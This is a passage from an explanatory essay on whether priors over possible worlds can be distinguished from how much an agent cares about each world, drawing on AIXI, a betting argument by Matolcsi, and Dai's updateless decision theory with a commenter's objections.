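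If Ada and Ben are each offered either one prize in the simple world or six in the complex world, Ada compares 0.9 × 1 with 0.1 × 6, and Ben compares 0.5 × 1.8 with 0.5 × 6 × 0.2. Both comparisons come to 0.9 against 0.6, so both choose the one prize in the simple world. If they then see something that is four times as likely in the complex world as in the simple one, both comparisons become 0.9 against 2.4, and both switch to the six prizes. No offer and no evidence about the two worlds will make Ada and Ben choose differently from each other. In general, we can multiply a world's weight by any positive number and divide the value of everything in it by the same number without changing how the agent behaves.

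AIXI's definition separates the prior weights from how much rewards count, because a reward of 1 counts the same in every environment. But this is Hutter's choice of description, and someone else could describe exactly the same behaviour with different prior weights by letting rewards count for more in some environments than in others.

Betting doesn't reliably separate them either. Matolcsi points out that someone who turns down ten dollars payable only if hyperinflation occurs may think hyperinflation is unlikely, or may think ten dollars would then buy very little. He suggests betting on something whose value stays the same, such as a happy planet appearing far away. That works well enough for hyperinflation but fails for a prior over whole worlds, because we would have to know how much a happy planet matters in each world, which is what Ada and Ben disagree about.

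If the weights express caring, evidence still plays its usual role in decisions. Suppose you look outside and see rain. The worlds in which you would have seen sunshine are still real and matter as much as before, but what you do after seeing rain doesn't affect them, so you can ignore them when deciding whether to take an umbrella. Dai connects this with updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses in advance what to do after each possible observation. In most situations, its choices match those of an agent that updates by Bayes' rule.

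However, evidence could no longer support the starting weights. The compactness of physical laws and the simplicity of RNA folds would be evidence about which worlds our choices affect, but not about how much to care about simple worlds. Someone who cared mainly about complicated worlds might live very badly by our standards without being wrong about any fact.

A commenter on Dai's post asks why, in that case, we shouldn't adopt a "wishful-thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything turns out well for us. Dai answers that we can't choose what we care about so easily, just as we can't decide to be delighted by everything. He suggests that if the commenter saw a conclusive proof that all possible worlds are real and still wouldn't spend all their money on lottery tickets, they may already care more about simple worlds.

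The commenter agrees that this is a good point but has another worry. They have tried wishful thinking, it failed, and they take this as evidence about what they will experience next. On the caring view, a copy of the commenter in some other world wishes for money and gets it, and the only remaining question is how much each copy matters. Anyone who thinks there is also a fact about which outcome they will experience still needs a prior that expresses what they expect.
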